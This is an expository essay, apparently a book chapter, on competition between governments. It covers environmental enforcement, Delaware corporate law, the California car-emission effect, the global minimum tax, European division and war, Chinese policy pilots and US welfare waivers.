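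In a race to the bottom, states would relax enforcement when rival states are laxer but would not tighten it when rivals are stricter. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007) tests for this pattern in state enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to one another, but they followed stricter rivals as well as laxer ones.

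His companion paper examined whether some kinds of states were more easily drawn into a race. States with small economies seemed the most likely, since one new plant matters more to them. In some comparisons, only these states responded, changing their enforcement by 7% to 14% when their rivals' enforcement changed by 10%. Under the Clean Water Act, however, only states with larger economies responded. States whose industries could move most easily showed no response, though they should have been the most vulnerable.

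Studies of whether states weaken environmental regulation to compete with each other have reached conflicting results. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found that states relaxed their enforcement of surface mining rules when it was stricter than their rivals' but did not tighten it when it was laxer. But Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet, who measured what manufacturers spent on controlling pollution, found that states responded to stricter rivals and not to laxer ones.

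In their later paper *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods use 35 years of data on mining and air pollution. They find the lopsided pattern, and for mining it is stronger under Republican presidents. This is the best evidence so far of an environmental race, partly because Konisky had not found that pattern in his earlier work. It concerns enforcement, though, and does not establish how much pollution followed.

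Federal minimum standards limit such a race only if states may exceed them and someone enforces them. Many states have forbidden their agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires, and Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom*, found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread. Federal enforcement has also fallen. A watchdog group counted 16 civil suits that the Justice Department filed on referral from the Environmental Protection Agency in the first year of President Trump's second term, 76% fewer than in President Biden's first year (Ars Technica, *Under Trump, EPA’s enforcement of environmental laws collapses, report finds*, 2026).

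### Delaware and company law

An American company can register in any state, wherever it does business, and the state of registration decides how its managers and shareholders must treat each other. New Jersey was the most popular choice until 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson pushed through strict laws against monopolies. Companies moved to Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's earlier, looser law. Delaware has about a million people, but roughly two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are registered there, and their fees and taxes supply a large part of its budget.

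William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that Delaware had won the competition to register companies by favouring managers, who choose where to register, over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that shareholders would pay less for shares in a company whose state let managers cheat them. The lower share price would make it harder for the company to raise money and easier for others to take it over, so managers would have reason to choose a state with good law.

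Share prices can help test whether competition between states for company registrations hurt shareholders. Robert Daines's *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) found that companies registered in Delaware were worth more than similar companies elsewhere from 1981 to 1996. Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) found an advantage only among small companies and none after 1996. Neither result fits a race to the bottom that seriously harmed shareholders, or suggests that Delaware's law was much better than other states' by the end of the 1990s.

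Competition then became fiercer. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a pay package for Elon Musk worth about $56 billion. Musk moved SpaceX's registration to Texas within weeks and Tesla's after a shareholder vote in June, and Dropbox moved its registration to Nevada. Delaware responded in March 2025 with a law that made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner and limited the company records they could demand. In November the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that it would move its registration to Texas. Delaware's supreme court restored Musk's pay in December and upheld the new law in early 2026.

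Texas let listed companies refuse certain lawsuits from shareholders who own less than 3% of the shares. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of stock. Both states reduced shareholders' ability to sue, which looks more like the race Cary described. But most large companies had stayed in Delaware, and its old rules may have encouraged too many lawsuits. If Winter was right, companies with weaker shareholder protection will sell for less, but the changes are too recent for share prices to show whether he was. His argument is also weaker where a founder controls enough votes to choose the state of incorporation, since investors who bought under the old rules cannot undo their purchase.

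### Product standards and the California effect

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern, in which strict rules in large, rich markets spread to other places. He called this the California effect. California began regulating car exhaust before the federal government did, and Congress let it keep setting stricter limits. Other states may adopt either the federal limits or California's, and more than a dozen have chosen California's.

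A company can move its factories more easily than its customers. A carmaker can leave California, but it must still meet California's rules to sell cars there, and the state accounts for about one in nine new cars sold in the country. Suppose a company sells a million cars nationwide, 110,000 of them in California, and a cleaner exhaust costs $100 per car. Adding it to the other 890,000 cars costs $89 million. If designing and building a separate version for the other states would cost $150 million, the company will sell the cleaner car everywhere. If the exhaust costs $200 per car, adding it to the other cars costs $178 million, so the company will make two versions.

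A similar calculation can lead companies to support strict rules. Vogel showed that German carmakers, which already built cars to American emission limits for export, had less to fear from tight European limits than French and Italian companies did, and the German government pressed for the tight limits.

Revesz distinguishes rules about a product from rules about how a factory makes it. Product rules that vary between states, such as limits on car exhaust, can break up a national market, because companies lose the savings of making one version. Factory rules do not have this effect. A steel mill in Indiana can sell to Californians without following California's rules on smoke, so California can't use access to its market to make the mill cut its smoke.

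California also needs federal permission to set its own car emission standards. In June 2025, Trump signed resolutions from Congress cancelling the state's authority to require that all new cars sold there be zero-emission by 2035, and California sued. A strict standard may also spread without being a good one, because carmakers follow it to reach Californian buyers, whether or not it improves the air in Ohio.

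### The global minimum tax

More than 130 countries agreed in October 2021 that large multinational groups should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country, under a scheme the OECD calls Pillar Two. The rules cover groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years (van Doremalen, Alrakhaimi and colleagues, *UAE Pillar Two Registration Deadline Fast Approaching*, 2026).

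Suppose a German group has a subsidiary in Isla, an imaginary country that taxes profits at 5%. The subsidiary earns €100 million, pays its staff €50 million and owns buildings and machines worth €100 million.

1. It pays Isla €5 million, which is 10 percentage points short of 15%.
2. The rules exempt some profit to allow for real activity. In 2026 the exemption is 9.4% of payroll and 7.4% of the value of buildings and machines, or €12.1 million here.
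3. The remaining €87.9 million owes a top-up of 10%, about €8.8 million, so the total tax rises to €13.8 million.

Isla has the first right to collect the top-up. If it does not, Germany collects it from the parent company. If the parent's country does not apply the rules either, other countries where the group operates can collect it. The group will pay the €8.8 million anyway, so Isla gains nothing by leaving the tax at 5%.

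An ordinary agreement would have needed Isla's consent, and small countries have good reason to refuse. Suppose that in the two-state example *r* is 2 but, with equal taxes, one state holds 20 units of capital and the other 80. The small state settles at a tax of 20 and the large one at 30. The small state attracts 20 extra units and collects 800. Under a common tax, it would collect that much only if the rate were at least 40. Ireland, whose rate was 12.5%, joined the 2021 agreement only after the others had dropped the words "at least" before "15%".

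By August 2026, more than 60 countries had put the minimum tax into effect, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026). They include Ireland and the United Arab Emirates, both once known for low business taxes. The exemption for real activity preserves some competition, because a country can still use low taxes to attract a large factory, though they are much less effective at attracting paper profits. If the subsidiary in Isla had a payroll of €500 million and buildings and machines worth €700 million, the top-up would be only about €120,000.

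In June 2025 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from two of the three ways of collecting the top-up, on the ground that American law already taxed their profits enough (Mayer Brown, a law firm, 2026). Congress dropped a proposed retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used the rules against American companies. In January 2026, 147 countries and territories accepted the exemption as part of a wider package. Only the United States qualified for it at that point, according to RSM, an accounting network.

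American groups still owe any top-up that the low-tax country collects (EY 2026). If Isla collects none, other countries cannot collect it instead. American tax on foreign profits averages high-tax and low-tax countries together, so Isla's 5% rate may again attract American groups. Isla now has less reason to collect the top-up from American groups than from German ones.

Governments have also begun to compete in other ways, as Revesz predicted for states. Under the rules, certain tax credits paid in cash, even to companies that owe no tax, reduce a company's measured rate less than ordinary tax breaks do. Ireland already refunds 35% of spending on research and development. Its current finance bill brings in the American exemption and, according to The Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026), would let companies claim more for research they outsource. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two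 Guidance* (2026) reports that in September the participating countries agreed that a tax will generally not count towards the 15% if a country charges it only when another country would otherwise collect the top-up. They also set out how they will review one another's laws.

The scheme has gone further than earlier attempts to limit tax competition because its members can tax a multinational group on profits it books in a country that refuses to join. But one country with a large enough economy used threats to get an exemption. Governments could hardly use the same method to limit races in weapons or AI development, because those races leave no unpaid tax for other countries to collect.

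### When a race is real

A race to the bottom is both likely and harmful when countries tax profits that companies can shift on paper. A company can move these profits by signing a contract, and every country publishes its tax rate. People who cannot move so easily, such as workers, then pay higher taxes on their wages or go without public services.

The other fields lack at least one of these conditions. Moving a steel mill is expensive, and it is harder for a company to look up how often a state's inspectors will visit than to look up a tax rate. This may be why the environmental race was hard to find, although people living beside the mill would bear much of the harm. Company registrations move almost as easily as profits, but new investors can refuse to buy shares in a badly governed company. Carmakers can see California's rules but cannot move the state's buyers elsewhere.

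In a real race to the bottom, low tax rates or weak enforcement spread whether or not they work, so a government that copies them learns only what its rivals are doing. Vanberg and Kerber wanted to stop governments from agreeing not to compete, and the minimum tax is such an agreement. It still lets countries try different rates above 15%, and Oates's reasoning about spillovers supports it to the extent that it stops one country from drawing away another's tax base. But nobody derived the 15% minimum from evidence about the best rate, and if it proves to be a mistake, more than 60 countries will have adopted it.

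## War as the price of competition between states

Governments fought over territory and tax revenue long before they competed to attract factories. Many historians credit the rivalry among European states with helping Europe grow rich. If they are right, some of the institutions behind modern prosperity may have come from a rivalry that also involved centuries of war.

### The argument from European division

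The argument has four steps:

1. Europe stayed divided after the western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century.
2. Division let people and ideas escape any one ruler.
3. Rivalry pushed rulers towards better institutions.
4. Escape and rivalry together helped bring sustained growth, in which incomes keep rising for generations instead of falling back.

Hardly anyone disputes that Europe stayed divided. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) report that it had 37 states in AD 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300. No empire after Rome held a large part of the continent for more than a few decades. China, by contrast, was unified for 1,008 of the years between AD 1 and 1800.

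Hume defended the Greek cities partly because people could escape from one to another. He thought small states kept any one authority from settling a question for everybody, and he wrote, in a passage Wohlgemuth quotes, that the cities' debates "sharpened the wits of men". Later, people and books also escaped bans by crossing borders. After the Inquisition had forbidden Galileo to publish, a Dutch printer brought out his last great book at Leiden in 1638. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, well over 100,000 Protestants left, taking skills such as silk weaving to England, Prussia and the Dutch Republic.

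The economic historian Joel Mokyr built on such cases in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). He argued that a competitive market for ideas, in which thinkers sought patrons and readers across borders, prepared the way for the Industrial Revolution. He also stressed that Europe's scholars shared Latin and often wrote to one another. Otherwise, a discovery made in one small state might have stayed there.

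In *The European Miracle* (1981), Eric Jones argued that rivalry between states restrained rulers whom no law could restrain, because a king who robbed his merchants risked driving them away to enrich a neighbouring state. The historian Walter Scheidel went further in *Escape from Rome* (2019), arguing that the Roman Empire's greatest contribution to modern growth was that it fell and was never restored. He reasoned that under one emperor, a single decision could have shut down an innovation everywhere.

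### How much of the pressure was military

Rulers worried more about armies than about merchants and scholars leaving. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2015) report that a European great power was at war in 95% of the years of the sixteenth century and 94% of the seventeenth. Governments regularly spent 80% or more of their money on their armed forces.

The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1990 that "states made war, and war made states". A ruler who wanted to survive needed an army and money to pay for it. To raise that money, he had to count people and land, hire officials to collect taxes, and often bargain with an assembly or lenders. The tax offices and assemblies remained after the war ended.

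Gennaioli and Voth point out a difficulty with this account. Medieval Europe was also full of wars, yet its rulers mostly failed to build strong states. They think the difference lay in whether money won wars. To see why that matters, suppose a ruler collects 100 in taxes, his rival collects 50, and the winner of a coming war will take both.

- If each side has an even chance whatever it spends, an extra 10 in taxes is worth only 5 to the ruler who raises it, because half the time his rival will take it.
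- If money strongly affects the odds, so that each side's chance depends on the square of its revenue, the extra 10 lifts his chance of winning from 80% to 83% and is worth 12.6.

A ruler who could raise the extra 10 at a cost of 8 would do so in peacetime, when it is worth 10. He would not do so if war were a coin toss, but he would if money decided the outcome. Where powerful nobles resisted and the cost was 15, he would not do it in any of the three cases. War can therefore discourage state-building, and even when it encourages some states to build, badly divided ones may give up the attempt.

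Gennaioli and Voth argue that cannon, expensive new fortresses and standing armies made money decisive in war after 1500, and they support this with data on 374 battles. Between 1500 and the 1780s, average tax per person rose from 1.5 to 15.5 times an urban worker's daily wage in England, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and 5% of it in 1780, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country.

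Philip Hoffman used similar reasoning to explain why Europeans took gunpowder weapons furthest. Gunpowder came from China, and armies across Asia used it expertly, so competition alone cannot explain Europe's lead. Hoffman's *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* models war as a tournament in which rulers learn by fighting.

A simplified version has two rulers competing for a province worth 100. Taking part costs each of them 10, and each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of whatever the two spend beyond that. If both raise money equally easily, each does best to spend 25. Each then expects to gain 15, and together they spend 70. Now suppose that raising money is three times as costly for one of them, perhaps because his subjects resist taxes. He could then expect to gain at most 6.25 before paying the 10 to take part, so he stays out, and there is no war through which anyone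 learns to make better guns.

In Hoffman's account, military technology improved only where rulers were evenly matched, fought often, spent heavily on war, relied on gunpowder and could copy one another. China put much of its military effort into fighting horsemen from the steppe, against whom early guns were of little use, and Japan largely stopped fighting once the Tokugawa shoguns had united it. European kings also had little reason to avoid war. Hoffman told the History News Network that they bore none of the costs of their wars, "not even the risk of losing their thrones after a defeat".

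Tilly and Hoffman explain well how states became better at raising money and firing guns, but it is less clear that war taught them to govern better. Defeat sometimes exposed a failing system. Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, and within a year its government issued an edict ending hereditary serfdom. Gennaioli and Voth add that a ruler who is building up his tax system gains more from accepting limits on his power, because they reduce opposition to the taxes.

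But in Poland, rivalry between states undid a reform. Any member of parliament could block its business, which had paralysed the country for generations. In 1791 the parliament adopted a constitution that abolished the veto. Russia invaded the next year, partly because Catherine the Great preferred a weak neighbour, and restored most of the old order.

### Two tests with China and Europe

Something else about Europeans, such as their law or religion, may have both kept Europe divided and made it rich. Two studies of why Europe was divided bear on this possibility.

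Ko and colleagues link China's unity and Europe's division to the direction of attack. China's main danger came from nomads to the north, and one large treasury could pay for a single defence. Vikings, Magyars and Arabs attacked Europe from several sides, which made a distant emperor less useful than a nearby king. In Chinese records divided into decades, each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a long-run increase of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the probability of unification. China averaged 2.5 such attacks per decade. When they used droughts and floods to isolate attacks that Chinese politics had not provoked, the estimate rose to about 20 points, but they warn that bad weather may have affected unification in other ways.

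The study also gives figures for the cost of division in ordinary years. In 1750 the average person in China paid 11.8 grams of silver in tax, about 6% of the cost of bare subsistence. The European average was 58 grams, or 27%, and most of that paid for armies and navies.

In Ko and colleagues' model, a united empire is cheaper to run but more fragile, and Chinese population figures fluctuate more sharply than European ones. They conjecture that these population collapses repeatedly interrupted China's technical progress. Their most striking example is the loss of about 30 million people, a third of China's population, between 1223 and 1292. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because China was divided between rival dynasties in the north and south when the Mongols attacked. The collapse of the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century fits the theory better.

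*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) used a simulation to test the idea, which Jared Diamond made famous, that mountains, forests and jagged coasts kept Europe divided. Critics had objected that China is more mountainous than Europe.

The researchers divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk from centre to corner. Every hexagon begins as its own state in 1000 BCE, and the simulation runs in five-year steps until 1500 CE. Border wars are more likely in fertile hexagons. On flat, temperate land, a state with twice its rival's total farm output wins two wars in three and annexes the disputed hexagon. In very rugged terrain, two-thirds of wars end with no change of territory. Border hexagons can also break away, especially from large states.

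The researchers measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region's territory and adding the squares. The result is 1 if one state holds the whole region and 0.2 if five states hold equal shares. They ran the simulation 30 times.

| What the simulation included | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles and real farmland | Passes 0.5 by about 500 CE, nearly 1 by 1500 | Still around 0.2 in 1500 |
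| No obstacles, real farmland | Unites first | Unites a few centuries later |
| Real obstacles, equally fertile land everywhere | Almost the same as with real farmland | Almost the same as with real farmland |
| No obstacles, equally fertile land everywhere | Unites at about Europe's pace | Unites at about China's pace |

China's mountains lie mostly in the south and west, away from the fertile northern plain, whereas the Alps and Pyrenees separate Europe's main centres. The northern plain gave one Chinese state enough resources to conquer the rest. Europe had no equivalent, so several middle-sized states grew up together. Even in simulations that started from the map of 250 CE, with Rome still in control, the Roman Empire never re-formed after it collapsed.

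The simulated rulers do not plan or make alliances, but the result still makes it less likely that Europe was divided because of some European virtue that also produced growth. The simulation ends in 1500 and does not model income growth, so it cannot show that division raised incomes. Comparing Europe with China also gives only two cases.

### Divided places that did not take off

China was also divided during the Warring States period, between 475 and 221 BCE, when seven large states and several smaller ones fought for control of it. Much of the European argument applies to this period. Philosophers travelled from court to court offering advice, and most of the schools of thought that shaped later China flourished. Gennaioli and Voth cite the period as one in which constant war did not produce highly capable states. That claim is hard to reconcile with the reforms in Qin, which introduced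 conscription, large irrigation works and a land register. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues note that Qin's rivals pursued the same reforms.

Qin then conquered the others. According to the traditional account, its first emperor had the books of rival schools burned. Competition by war may end with a single winner. If the simulation is right, Europe avoided this mainly because of where its mountains and farmland lie.

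India is a harder case for the theory. In the simulations a large state usually forms in the north, but no state unites the whole subcontinent. In the eighteenth century, after the Mughal Empire broke up, successor states such as Mysore and the Maratha powers fought constantly, hired European officers and copied European guns. Although they also had scholars, bankers and a huge textile trade, a British trading company conquered them. Insight Turkey's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2017), a review of Hoffman's book, lists India among the places that did not meet all of his conditions. Southeast Asia was more fragmented than Europe, but its states were mostly small and fragile.

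Defenders of the argument reply that growth needs medium-sized states, a shared scholarly culture and centuries without a conqueror. Each condition is plausible, but defenders chose these conditions knowing which region had succeeded, and there is no second success to test them against.

Comparisons within Europe do not help much either. Germany before Napoleon had some 300 territories and Italy about a dozen states, yet the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, which had a strong central government and, after England and Scotland united in 1707, one of the largest free-trade areas in Europe. Britain also had cheap coal and an overseas empire, and economic historians still disagree about how much each contributed. There is good evidence that Europe's division protected some thinkers and pushed rulers to build tax systems. The claim that it caused sustained growth is a reasonable guess,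 and perhaps division was necessary but far from sufficient.

### Counting the dead

Historians' estimates of war deaths vary widely, especially for earlier centuries. Hunger and disease often killed more people than weapons did. The figures here are rough and come from the general literature.

| War | Deaths | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years War, 1618–48 | 4.5–8 million | Around a fifth of the Holy Roman Empire |
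| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, 1792–1815 | 3.5–6 million | 2–3% of Europeans |
| First World War, 1914–18 | 15–20 million | About 3% of Europeans |
| Second World War in Europe, 1939–45 | About 40 million | About 7% of Europeans |
| Taiping Rebellion in China, 1850–64 | 20–30 million | 5–7% of Chinese |

A single government did not guarantee peace. The Taiping Rebellion was a civil war in a united empire, and Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people, but only two in Europe. Rivalry between European states brought frequent wars and heavy taxes, but before the twentieth century Europe's wars were not the deadliest in the world.

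Many of the people who suffered from Europe's military progress lived outside Europe. H-France Review (2018) quotes Hoffman's remark that the lead in weapons made it easier for Europeans "to specialize in extortion rather than peaceful trade". European and American ships took about 12.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic, and nearly two million of them died on the way. Anyone who credits European competition with modern prosperity also has to hold it at least partly responsible for these deaths.

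Someone who accepts the whole argument might still think the growth was worth the wars. Since 1800, average incomes worldwide have risen more than tenfold and life expectancy has more than doubled, and billions of people have shared these gains. But the people killed in the wars did not agree to this exchange, and the reasoning holds only if the growth would not have happened without the wars.

Nuclear weapons change the expected death toll from war between states. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could put enough soot into the air to ruin harvests around the world and starve more than five billion people. Other scientists think much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. If the estimate is right, a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a war each year amounts to an average of five million deaths a year, compared with the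 six to seven million people a year killed by the Second World War in Europe.

Averages also don't show whether a war leaves governments that can learn from it. After 1648 or 1945, neighbours and survivors could study what had gone wrong and try something else. A war that starved most of humanity would leave few governments to do so.

Nuclear weapons have probably helped to prevent a third world war. But a state that can destroy its attacker need not fear conquest, so it no longer has the reason to reform that Prussia had in 1806. North Korea has kept one of the world's worst economic systems and built nuclear weapons to protect it. War now puts much less pressure on nuclear-armed states to improve than it once did, and it carries far greater risk.

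### Whether discovery needs war

Wohlgemuth defines the competition he favours as "peaceful rivalry", which excludes much of the history he draws on. There is some evidence that competition can be separated from war, since some governments have competed for generations without fighting.

American states have not fought one another since 1865, but they have kept trying different policies and sometimes copying what worked, as Volden found with children's health insurance. The Swiss cantons last fought one another in 1847, in a war that killed around a hundred people.

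The European Union is the most telling case, because its members fought the wars in the table. It also shows that law can create competition between states that once competed by war. In the 1970s Germany prohibited the sale of cassis, a French blackcurrant liqueur, because it contained less than the 25% alcohol that German law required of fruit liqueurs. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1979 that a product lawfully made and sold in one member country may generally be sold in the others, unless a country has a pressing reason to prohibit it, such as public health. German drinkers could then choose between liqueurs made under German rules and liqueurs made under French ones.

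Economic growth did not depend on fighting. Income per person in western Europe grew by about 4% a year from 1950 to 1973, roughly three times as fast as in the decades before 1914, when the great powers were arming against one another. Part of this growth came from recovery after the Second World War and the adoption of American methods, so peace does not explain all of it.

Governments are under less pressure to reform quickly when they compete peacefully than when they face war. A state threatened by war might have dropped the Common Agricultural Policy sooner, but it would have done so because of the expense, and it might have kept a cheaper policy that did more harm. The outcome of a war also depends on a country's generals, allies, size and luck as well as its laws, so even a clear defeat seldom shows which law was at fault. Comparing two school systems gives more specific evidence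 about schools.

These peaceful groups all had help keeping the peace. Federations have a common government to do it, and American troops and the shared fear of the Soviet Union held western Europe together while its common institutions grew. Foreign rivalry also prompted some reforms inside federations. Americans had complained about their schools for years, but Congress voted large sums for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. The money came within a year and without any fighting, though the Soviet Union was a military rival. Nobody has yet observed a federation without foreign rivals, so it is uncertain how hard its members would push one another to improve.

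## Policy experiments run by one central government

A central government can try a policy in a few places, look at the results, and then extend or drop it, without relying on competition between its provinces. Few governments have done this as often as China's, so China offers the most relevant evidence on whether one authority can experiment with its own policies.

### How a Chinese pilot becomes national policy

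In 2011 the Chinese government chose five cities and two provinces, all among the most developed in the country, to test markets in carbon emission permits. It extended the policy nationwide in 2021. In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann called this approach "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials may come up with a policy, as they do in American states, but the central leadership decides whether to protect it, test it further or impose it on everyone.

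Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, describe the usual steps:

1. An idea appears, often in a city or county. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80% of new ones began locally.
2. If a central ministry takes up the idea, it publishes guidelines and chooses "experimentation points". It usually picks provinces, which then pick cities or counties. About 40% of trials let local governments volunteer.
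3. Each chosen government publishes its own plan.
4. The ministry may add more places in later waves. The average trial has just over two waves and lasts a little over two years.
5. If the ministry judges the trial a success, it turns some of the sites into "demonstration zones" for other officials to study, and a central document makes the policy national.

The government rarely cancels a failed pilot openly. It usually lets the policy stop spreading. Between 2017 and 2021, for example, 14 provinces tried insurance for farmers against natural catastrophes, and the policy went no further. A pilot may lapse because the policy did not work, because it cost too much or because the public objected, and a province that has the same idea ten years later may find it hard to learn why the earlier pilot ended.

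Pilots can also weaken opposition to reform. *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann 2008) follows the reform of China's state-owned companies from 1978. Trials gave managers and officials practice with new methods and weakened the beliefs and interests that protected the old system. But broad reform came only under foreign pressure, from the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s and the negotiations over joining the World Trade Organization, as Heilmann acknowledges. His example of the delay, recounted by the Tokyo Foundation, is bankruptcy law. Officials began working on national rules in 1983, when state companies were piling up debt, but China did not have its full bankruptcy law until 2007.

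### What 633 experiments taught the centre

Wang and Yang identified 633 policy experiments that China's central ministries ran between 1980 and 2020. About 46% never became national policy, so the government rejected many of the ideas it tried. These figures come from their 2021 working paper. Both that paper and the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Wang and Yang 2025) conclude that the government tried policies mostly in favourable places, that local officials made extra efforts during trials that were not repeated afterwards, and that the central government did not fully account for either.

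In 80.7% of the Chinese experiments, the places that took part had a higher average income per person in the year before the trial than the places that did not. If officials had chosen places at random, this would have happened in about half of the experiments. The income gap was statistically significant at the 10% level in half of all experiments, compared with the tenth expected under random selection. China's planning agency says that trial sites should be "fairly representative", so favouring richer places was not the official intention.

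Wang and Yang trace nearly half of the bias to politics. A prefecture (a city with its surrounding counties) joined more experiments in years when its leader had better prospects of promotion, judging by age, rank and time in office. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry assigned that province 28.8% more experiments. Places with recent unrest were less likely to take part.

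The bias toward rich places was slightly larger for simple trials, which involved a single ministry, than for complicated ones, which suggests that it didn't arise because rich places are better at running complicated trials. Trials in rich places are a poor way to approve a policy, but they can still be a good way to reject one, because a policy that fails with a rich place's advantages will probably fail elsewhere.

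For the second finding, Wang and Yang added a further comparison to the difference-in-differences method. They compared categories of spending within each county, because a county having a good year would spend more on everything. Suppose a county joins a farming trial, and its spending on farming rises by 8% while its other spending rises by 3%. If both kinds of spending rise at the same rate in counties outside the trial, the trial accounts for the extra 5%. In the real data, each trial raised spending in its own field by about 5%, and by more where the local leader had strong hopes of promotion. When the same policies went national, places that had not taken part in the trials did not increase their spending.

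A central government evaluating policy trials should discount results from rich places with extra money. Wang and Yang tested whether the centre did this by looking at luck that could improve a trial's results but was unrelated to the policy's merits. Counties earn money by converting farmland into building land, and how much they earn depends partly on how flat the county is and on national interest rates. When a county's land income doubled for these reasons during a trial, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. When a prefecture happened to get a new leader during the trial whose career incentives were one standard deviation stronger than the previous leader's, the chance rose by 7.1 percentage points. Changes of leader before the trial had no such effect.

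Ministers may have misread the figures, or counties with more money may have lobbied harder. Either way, the decision depended partly on something irrelevant to whether the policy worked.

After the policies went national, their average effect on local growth was 74% smaller than it had been in the trials. Places that resembled the trial sites gained more than the rest, which favoured richer regions.

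One reform let provinces deal with their counties without going through the cities in between. The first trials were mostly in rich counties, which grew faster as a result, while poorer counties did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out across the whole country. They present this as an example of early trial sites giving misleading results. But the system may also have worked, because the government extended the trial to poorer counties over the following years and never made the reform national.

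The study leaves out local trials that the central government never endorsed. It also does not compare trials with adopting untested policies nationwide, so it is not evidence that China would have done better without trials.

### Provinces or ministries

Some centralized countries are much better placed than others to test policies on a small scale. Qian, Roland and Xu (2005), in *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations*, explain this by comparing two ways of organizing a company. General Motors in the 1930s had the multi-divisional form, or M-form, with self-contained divisions such as Chevrolet and Oldsmobile. Ford in the 1920s had the unitary form, or U-form, with separate departments for manufacturing and sales. A country run through its provinces resembles General Motors, and one run through specialist ministries resembles Ford.

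The parts of a reform must fit together. If a government closes a bankrupt factory, somebody has to support the workers and somebody has to sell the machines. A governor who controls all of this can adjust when something unexpected happens. If each part belongs to a different ministry, only the capital can coordinate them, and it has to rely on reports that may be wrong. A trial in one province makes the capital's job harder, because it has to make the new arrangement work there while the old one continues elsewhere, and it saves the capital little. Qian and colleagues model each report as right with some probability *λ* and show that a government divided into specialized ministries (a "U-form" organization) always does better by trying a reform everywhere than by trying it in one part.

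An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows the value of a small trial. Two provinces are considering a reform that costs 20 to set up in each. If it is good, it adds 50 a year to a province's output until ten years from now. If it is bad, it costs a province 50 in the first year, and officials then drop it. Officials can start in both provinces at once, or start in one and extend the reform to the other a year later if it works.

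| Chance that the reform is good | Expected gain, both provinces at once | Expected gain, one province first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −30 | 28 |
| 50% | 410 | 420 |
| 80% | 740 | 714 |

A government that had to act everywhere at once would reject the reform with a 10% chance of success, while one that could start in a single province would try it. If a reform is very likely to work, the loss from delaying it elsewhere is greater than the loss avoided by testing it first. Specialist ministries also save money by doing the same job for the whole country, so in the model they do better where most reforms succeed.

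Qian and colleagues say that evidence from China and the Soviet Union fits the model. Moscow ran most Soviet industry through specialist ministries, and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1987 law giving state enterprises more freedom took effect across most of industry at the start of 1988. Chinese provinces and counties ran many of their own factories, so Beijing could open a few special economic zones on the south coast from 1980 and leave the rest of the country alone.

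In 1967 Soviet planners let the Shchekino chemical works, south of Moscow, shed surplus workers and share part of the saved wages among those who stayed. A single factory was self-contained enough for a small trial. Productivity rose sharply, and hundreds of other enterprises took up the scheme. Ministries then broke the terms that had made the trial work by taking back the savings, and managers lost interest.

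Wang and Yang found that some Chinese ministries ran significantly fewer experiments after taking direct control of their local offices, which had previously answered to local governments. They also found that a leader's promotion prospects affected participation almost only in experiments run by ministries that still worked through local governments. Local control makes small trials possible, but it also lets ambitious officials arrange for them to succeed. Qian and colleagues deliberately left incentives out of their model.

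### American welfare waivers

American welfare policy before 1996 shows that a central government can get reliable results from trials it does not run. The main cash benefit for poor families with children, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, followed many national rules, but from 1962 the federal government could waive them for states that wanted to try something else. In the late 1980s it began to require that waivers not add to federal spending. Checking this meant estimating what a state would have spent under the old rules, and the most reliable way to do that was to keep some families, chosen at random, on those rules. By 1996 more than forty states had waivers. *Fighting for Reliable Evidence* (2013) describes this history and was written by Judith Gueron and Howard Rolston, who worked on the trials for the research organization MDRC and the federal government.

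State welfare experiments had mixed results. Minnesota let parents who found work keep more of their benefits and required long-term recipients to look for work or train. Among single parents who had been on welfare for a long time, the program raised employment by about 35% and earnings by about 23%, but it cost the government more. Florida tried a time limit on benefits in one county. Families subject to the limit earned more than the comparison group, but their benefits fell by about as much.

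A randomized trial in one place does not show whether a programme will work elsewhere. MDRC ran a randomized study of California's job programme in six counties and found that the programme raised single parents' earnings over three years by 22% on average and by 49% in Riverside, which pushed people to take a job quickly and had an unusually energetic director. Many other places copied Riverside. Joseph Hotz, Guido Imbens and Jacob Klerman followed the same families for nine years and reported in 2006 that Riverside's lead over counties that had emphasized education and training had faded.

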